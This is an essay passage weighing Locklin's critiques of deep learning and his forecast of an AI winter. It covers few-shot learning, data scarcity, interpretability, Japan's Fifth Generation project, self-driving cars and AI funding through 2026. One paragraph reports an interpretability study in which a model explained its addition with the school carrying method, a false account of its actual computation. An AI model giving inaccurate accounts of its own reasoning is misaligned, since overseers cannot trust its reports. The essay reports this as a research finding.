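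Once trained, however, a model may need very few examples to take on a new task. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann, Ryder and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, showed this. The model's input contained up to 32 solved examples of a task, followed by a new case, and its weights stayed fixed. GPT-3 averaged 71.8 points on a set of eight language-understanding tests. BERT-Large, an earlier model further trained on about 125,000 labeled examples for the same tests, scored 69.0. The best specially trained system still scored much higher, at 89.

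A more convincing test used Kalamang, a language of western New Guinea with fewer than 200 speakers and almost no presence on the web. In *Gemini 1.5*, Google's Gemini Team (2024) gave a model a grammar of about 500 pages, a word list and about 400 translated sentences. From these it learned to translate from English into Kalamang about as well as a person who had studied the same material. The model had already been trained on trillions of words in other languages, but the person also knew a language beforehand.

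The developer has to train the model on trillions of words only once, and millions of users then benefit, each supplying a handful of examples. The older objection that deep learning needs a huge labeled collection has largely lost its force for a company with forty sample invoices, though the company must supply them again in each new conversation.

Robots have less of this advantage because there is no comparably large collection of recorded grips and footsteps to start from. Simulated practice can substitute for some of that data, but Dahlen lists slow simulators among the field's unsolved problems and notes that they are not speeding up the way the models are.

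Even training text may run short. Villalobos, Ho, Sevilla and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Will we run out of data?* that there are about 300 trillion tokens of usable public text written by people, and that developers would exhaust them between 2026 and 2032 if training sets kept growing at the same rate. Training on problems with checkable answers eases the shortage because a model can generate unlimited attempts of its own. This helps mainly in mathematics and programming, which is one more reason to expect uneven progress.

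### Opacity

People who call neural networks opaque may mean that nobody knows why a network gave an answer, or that nobody knows how often its answers are wrong. Locklin's 2014 complaint about the lack of error bars concerned the second problem, which is much easier because methods such as conformal prediction don't require looking inside the network.

Hooker and Hooker (2017), in *Machine Learning and the Future of Realism*, called the output of a learning algorithm "naked predictions", numbers that come with no account of what in the world they refer to. A physicist's equation contains terms such as mass and force, and one can ask whether those exist, but the weights of a network don't correspond to anything of that kind, at least on the surface. Hooker and Hooker saw this as a possible victory for the view that science only needs to predict, not describe reality.

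Error rates alone cannot show whether a model that gives no reasons for its predictions is safe to use, as a case from medicine shows. In the 1990s researchers trained several programs to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. A neural network was the most accurate. But another program, which learned readable rules from the same records, had a rule that asthma lowers the risk of death. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou, Gehrke and colleagues, 2015) explains that hospitals had sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where the extra care saved many of them. The rule was correct for the records, but following it would have been deadly because it would have sent those patients home. The researchers decided not to use the network on patients, because it had probably learned the same pattern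 and no test on the old records could have exposed the problem.

An error rate is valid only while conditions stay the same, and knowing the reason for an answer helps people see when conditions have changed. Asking a language model for its reasons isn't enough, as Lindsey, Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) found when they traced the inner workings of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. They trained a second, more readable network to imitate the model's internal calculations. Each of its units, called features, tends to respond to one recognizable thing, such as Texas or numbers ending in 9. The researchers then graphed which features had influenced which others on the way to an answer.

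When the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, features for Texas became active first and led to "Austin". The researchers tested this by replacing the Texas features with those for California, and the answer changed to "Sacramento". This showed that the model had used the intermediate step instead of relying only on a stored link between Dallas and Austin. For 36 + 59, it used two paths at once, one that estimated the rough size of the sum and one that calculated the last digit, 5. When asked how it had done the sum, the model gave the school method of carrying the one. That explanation presumably came from people's writing, and it was a false account of the model's own arithmetic.

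These results show that researchers can learn something about why a network gives an answer, but they are still far from being able to get an explanation on demand. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The readable network is an imperfect copy, so the graph leaves out some of what the original does, including the computation that determines which earlier words the model attends to. Even for prompts of a few dozen words, a person needed hours to understand one graph, and the agents of 2026 work through documents and programs thousands of times as long.

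## The forecast of a new AI winter

Locklin's forecast of an AI winter appears in his 2019 essay on the Fifth Generation project, a Japanese government program of the 1980s that aimed to build intelligent computers. It consists of the remark that promising an intelligent talking computer "in 1982 or 2019" was much like promising a web browser in 1492. His 2014 article contains no such forecast. Readers took the 2019 essay as a warning about the AI boom then under way. One reader summarized it as the same hype again, with China replacing Japan as the Asian menace.

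Neither the comparison nor Locklin's praise in December 2025 for Smil's criticism of the "AI hypewagon" has a deadline. One can therefore judge the forecast only by whether funding, research and public faith have moved toward a winter or away from one since 2019, though the three need not move together.

Spelled out, the argument from the comparison to a new winter has three premises:

1. Funders pay for AI because its promoters promise general ability, meaning a machine that can do most of what a person can.
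2. The current methods cannot provide it.
3. Funders will leave once they realize this.

The early decades of AI fit this pattern fairly well. Open Philanthropy's (2016) study of old AI forecasts cites a claim that John McCarthy founded Stanford's AI project in 1963 with the goal of building a fully intelligent machine within ten years. Some of the optimism may have come from a belief that solving chess would roughly amount to solving intelligence.

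The second premise is stronger than it needs to be. A winter can come even if the technology eventually works, because funders leave when results take longer than they are willing to wait. In the 1950s, for example, the press expected Rosenblatt's perceptron to lead to machines that translated instantly. According to *The prospect of an AI winter*, adequate machine translation arrived only in the mid-2010s, when DeepL and Google Translate adopted deep learning. The prediction was right about neural networks but more than fifty years early, which was no use to the people who had paid for the research.

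### Japan's Fifth Generation project

In October 1981 Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry (MITI) held a conference to announce its fifth-generation computer project. *Introduction to the fifth generation* places the project alongside national projects in supercomputing and robotics. A new research institute, ICOT, began work in 1982 on a ten-year plan. MITI counted four earlier generations of computers, the latest built on microprocessors. Fifth-generation machines would work with facts and rules, whereas earlier ones had mostly handled numbers and records. The planners also wanted to answer the accusation that Japan exploited foreign research without contributing any, so they promised to share their results with the world.

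The computers were to run logic programs. In logic programming, a person writes facts, such as "Tokyo is in Japan" and "Japan is in Asia", and rules, such as "if A is in B and B is in C, then A is in C". To check whether Tokyo is in Asia, the computer searches for a B that contains Tokyo and is in Asia, finds Japan, and returns "yes". A harder question may require searching through millions of combinations of facts and rules. ICOT planned to divide the search among many processors working at once.

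Faster searching did not solve the main problem, which was that people had to supply the knowledge. A reader of Locklin's essay who had studied at Stanford in the mid-1980s recalled that an expert system produced pretty much what somebody had put in, and that large sets of rules tended to contain contradictions. If the rules are that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, a program can prove that a penguin both flies and does not. In standard logic anything follows from a contradiction, so searching faster does not make the program's conclusions reliable.

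The project alarmed the United States. In their 1983 book *The Fifth Generation*, Edward Feigenbaum, a leading developer of expert systems, and the science writer Pamela McCorduck predicted that knowledge engineering would dominate computing by the 1990s, and that America was in deep trouble unless it organized its own systematic effort. American companies formed a research consortium, MCC. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, began its Strategic Computing program, which was aimed at autonomous vehicles, pilots' assistants and battle management, according to the history website Brewminate. DARPA spent about a billion dollars on the program between 1983 and 1993, according to Roland's history *Strategic Computing* (2002). Britain responded with the Alvey program.

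By 1992 Japan had spent more than $400 million. ICOT had built working machines with hundreds of processors, but no computer that could reason and converse like a person. Ordinary computers had also become so fast and cheap that industry had little use for special ones. KubeDojo's *The Japanese Threat* reports that a two-year follow-on project began in April 1993 and moved ICOT's programming language to ordinary Unix machines, and that the institute closed in March 1995. Executives told The New York Times that such programs could be worthwhile even without a useful product, and the newspaper noted that this one had trained hundreds, perhaps thousands, of engineers in advanced computer science.

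Japan's Fifth Generation project is a weaker precedent for an AI winter than it looks, because the Japanese government funded it for the full ten years and then for two more, even though it missed its main goal. The sudden losses of the late 1980s hit companies that sold expert systems and the special computers for running them, and whose customers could simply stop buying.

### The replies to Locklin's essay

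The essay set off a long online discussion among programmers and researchers, some of whom had worked on the rival projects of the 1980s. Several complained that hindsight makes any failure look obvious, and that people might now also laugh at ARPANET, the American network that grew into the internet, if it had failed.

But some people did foresee the Japanese failure. Reviewing Feigenbaum and McCorduck's book for The New York Review of Books in 1983, the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum thought the prospects for anything like full success "very dim" if words such as "judgment" and "understanding" kept their usual meanings. He expected some remarkable hardware, though nothing radically ahead of American designs. That is close to what happened, and he based his forecast on an argument about what the planners were promising.

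Other readers pointed to ambitious projects that had worked, including Apollo, the Manhattan Project and SpaceX's reusable boosters. One thought the essay's answer was that engineers could break these projects into smaller problems, and called this an after-the-fact story. A defender of the essay replied that a real plan begins by identifying the gaps in what people know how to do, and that nobody could even identify the gaps between the computers of 1982 and an intelligent one.

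This is a good criticism of the Fifth Generation project but a much weaker one of deep learning, because developers of language models never needed a list of the missing pieces of intelligence. They could measure how well a network predicted text, build a larger one, and see whether the errors fell. Repeating this produced many abilities that nobody had planned for individually.

In the discussion, a reader also corrected Locklin, who had mocked the planners for thinking that optical databases would allow image search and wrote that it was "not clear what they had in mind". The reader explained that when patterned light passes through a lens, the lens produces the pattern's Fourier transform, which describes a picture as a sum of regular waves. With the transforms of two pictures, one can check whether a tank in the first probably also appears in the second. A lens does its part of the calculation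 in about a nanosecond, many orders of magnitude faster than any digital computer of the time. The approach did not succeed, but it was reasonable to try.

One reader thought the gloating was misplaced because the bust had also destroyed useful science. Logic programming shrank to a niche after the project ended, and nobody knows what researchers would have discovered if the funding had lasted. But the boom had also done some damage. A former junior researcher in Britain recalled that the Alvey program had made it very hard to get funding for anything outside it.

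Someone else objected that Siri and Alexa already talked fairly well in 2019. The reply was that the Japanese had wanted far more, a machine that could understand meaning and do abstract design work as people do. That distinction was fair at the time, but language models have since learned to hold spoken conversations and to design and write working programs from a description. People can still dispute whether this is intelligence, but a talking computer that does much of what the Japanese planners wanted was only a few years away when Locklin compared it to the web browser in 1492, which was five centuries away.

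### Self-driving cars

A year before Locklin's essay, the computer vision researcher Filip Piekniewski made a bolder forecast. In a 2018 post, which also appeared in VentureBeat as *The AI winter is well on its way*, he argued that the winter was already approaching. Much of his evidence came from self-driving cars. Companies that test them in California must report disengagements, when a human driver takes over from the software, and the reports for 2017 showed that cars with Nvidia's equipment could not go ten miles without one. Tesla's Autopilot could not stop at an intersection, recognize a traffic light or get through a roundabout, and Tesla had not completed the autonomous coast-to-coast drive it had promised. Popular Science also reported that self-driving cars were the reason scientists worried about another winter.

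These failures were real, but the best company, Waymo, was doing far better. Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving project, reported 63 disengagements in about 352,000 miles that year, or one every 5,600 miles. The companies' figures are not strictly comparable, because each chose its own roads and had some freedom in what it counted. But a gap of several hundredfold suggests that Piekniewski's examples reflected the limits of the weaker systems more than the limits of the technology.

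For a while, events seemed to support Locklin's forecast. In September 2021, Fortune's *A.I. keeps on trucking despite threats of a long and cold winter* (2021) reported that the self-driving company Argo AI was joining Ford and Walmart to start deliveries in Miami, Austin and Washington. Thirteen months later, a column in the same magazine, *A long, cold winter is here for self-driving cars* (Oreskovic, 2022), observed that companies tested their prototypes in sunny places because the technology could not really handle snow. Ford and Volkswagen shut Argo down eight days after that. In January 2023, the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who publishes a yearly scorecard of technology predictions, noted that Amazon had also given up its autonomous delivery project. Tesla's chief executive had promised a million robotaxis for 2020, and Brooks put the number on the road at "solidly zero". In December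 2024, General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis of its subsidiary Cruise, which investors had once valued at $30 billion.

The three premises nearly held for driverless cars. Promoters had promised a car that could drive anywhere, the methods could not provide one on time, and several large funders left. But work on the technology continued. Brooks took driverless taxi rides in 2022, in the middle of the slump, and by the end of 2025 Waymo was carrying paying passengers without a driver in several American cities.

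Waymo's cars still sometimes need human help. According to ArcaMax, a blackout in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 left much of the company's fleet stuck in the streets because the traffic lights had gone dark. Waymo acknowledged that its cars occasionally "require a confirmation check" from a human in such situations. If each of 1,000 cars needed one minute of help every ten hours, on average fewer than two would need it at any moment, and a handful of staff could cope. If a blackout confused all 1,000 cars at once, the same staff could not help them all. A service can therefore be reliable on ordinary days but fail badly when one unfamiliar event affects every car.

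It is less clear that the investors of the 2010s had been fooled. *Self-driving car bets*, a post on the forum LessWrong, disputes the usual story of wild overoptimism. According to the post, most experts and people in technology thought that self-driving cars were unlikely to be ready by 2023, and investors were only optimistic enough to bet on a speculative technology. Such a bet can be sensible even when it will probably fail. If a stake of $1 billion has a one-in-ten chance of growing to $30 billion and is otherwise lost, its average payoff is

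0.1 × $30 billion + 0.9 × $0 = $3 billion

or three times the cost. Investors who reason like this expect most of their bets to fail, so a failure need not drive them out of the field. Customers are less forgiving. Brooks pointed out that normal people will not keep paying $15,000 for self-driving software that they have to watch all the time.

### Funding, research and public faith since 2019

The closest thing to a general AI winter came in 2022. Stanford's AI Index estimated that private investment in AI worldwide fell by roughly a quarter from 2021, to about $92 billion, the first annual fall in a decade. After a few more years like that, Piekniewski and Locklin would have seemed right. But OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and investors quickly returned.

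The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz is an example of how a disappointed funder may keep investing. In 2020, the firm wrote in *The New Business of AI (and How It's Different From Traditional Software)* that AI companies often made less profit on each sale than software companies, partly because they spent so much on cloud computing, and that some looked more like service businesses. Yet it promised to keep investing heavily. In 2023, it argued in *The Economic Case for Generative AI and Foundation Models* that AI had long produced "mind-bending results" without producing attractive businesses, but that the new generative systems looked very different. An investor in AI has an obvious interest in this conclusion, but the firm had stayed in the field even after noticing the gap between promise and profit years earlier.

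Customers also put up with flaws. Fortune reported in September 2021 that New York University researchers had tested a programming assistant from GitHub, a Microsoft subsidiary, and found security flaws in about 40 percent of the code it wrote for certain tasks where security mattered. Programmers bought the product anyway, since they could check and correct its suggestions. Passengers in a self-driving car can't do this, which helps explain why writing code became a large business for AI much sooner than driving did.

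By late 2026, AI funding was very far from a winter. The Associated Press, in *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), reported that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, went public on November 19 by selling 980 million shares at $83 each. The sale raised about $81 billion, and the share price rose 17 percent on the first day. After adjusting for inflation, the amount raised was well over fifty times what Japan had spent on the entire Fifth Generation project.

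Some of the money is borrowed, which makes a sudden reversal more dangerous because bondholders, unlike shareholders, expect payment on fixed dates. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue more than $300 billion of bonds during the year. The Bank of England called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". Financing is circular when, for example, a chip maker invests in an AI company that spends the money on the chip maker's products. Both companies appear to be doing well, but a setback at one quickly hurts the other.

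The benefits to customers are harder to find. In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consulting firm McKinsey found that 37 percent of surveyed companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, a share that had not grown. This is the best current evidence for the forecast, because a company that sees no gain may eventually stop paying for AI. But the share doesn't measure the size of the effect, so it would stay flat even if the companies that already benefit gained ten times as much. Companies may also need years to reorganize their work before a new tool affects their profits.

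Research has grown too. NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences, received about 6,700 submissions in 2019 and more than 21,000 in 2025. During the second AI winter, by contrast, attendance at AI conferences fell for years. The number of papers is a poor measure of progress, especially now that AI can help write them, but the gains on difficult exams and the new mathematical proofs also suggest that progress has not stalled. Even Brooks, who compared the excitement about artificial general intelligence to a wave of imagined drone sightings, wrote in the same scorecard that AI had made significant progress over the past decade and that people were applying the new tools widely in science and technology.

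Public faith is the one area that has moved partly toward a winter. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share of Americans who felt more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI rose from 37 percent in 2021 to 50 percent in 2025. Locklin forecast a different loss of faith, in which people decide that AI does not work, whereas people who fear losing their jobs to AI presumably think it works quite well.

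### Crashes and the technical critique

Falling share prices could still turn the public against AI. *AI Winter Sets In*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a hypothetical in which major AI companies' earnings fall severely short, press coverage then turns from optimism to relentless criticism, and the limits of current technology discredit the entire field. In this scenario, the financial trouble comes first and the technical criticism becomes popular afterwards. Locklin argues for the opposite order, in which funders leave because they have understood what the technology cannot do.

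To tell these cases apart, it helps to know what a share price depends on. *Is the AI industry in a bubble*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, defines a bubble as a period when prices greatly exceed the value that long-term fundamentals justify. For a company whose profits will grow steadily forever and go entirely to its owners, a standard formula for that value is

V = P / (r − g)

where P is next year's profit, r the yearly return that investors demand and g the yearly growth of profits. With a profit of $30 billion, a required return of 10 percent and growth of 7 percent, the company is worth 30 / 0.03, or $1,000 billion. If investors lower their estimate of growth to 5 percent, it is worth 30 / 0.05, or $600 billion. The price has dropped by 40 percent although the company's products are as good as before and its profits are still growing.

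The same drop happens if growth stays at 7 percent and rising interest rates lead investors to demand 12 percent instead of 10, even if nobody has changed their mind about AI. A crash would therefore show that investors had paid too much or that interest rates had risen. It would support the technical critique only if it happened because the systems failed at the work customers were paying for, for example if companies canceled their coding agents because correcting the errors took longer than writing the code.

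A crash might not produce a winter. The blogger Carlos Fenollosa considers current valuations inflated but expects an "AI autumn" at worst, because the hardware and the models have value of their own, unlike the social networks for dogs that attracted money in 2000. Fenollosa is probably right about the models, since a trained network keeps working after its developer's share price collapses. The hardware is less likely to keep its value. The special computers for expert systems also worked as their makers claimed, but they lost most of their value once cheaper workstations could run the same programs.

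High investment is equally poor evidence against the critique. The governments and companies that paid for AI in the 1980s were also confident, partly because they were watching each other. DARPA's billion dollars reflected American fear of Japan and was not evidence that expert systems could do what Feigenbaum and McCorduck expected. Today's investors may likewise be buying because their competitors are, or because they think a small chance of success is worth the money.
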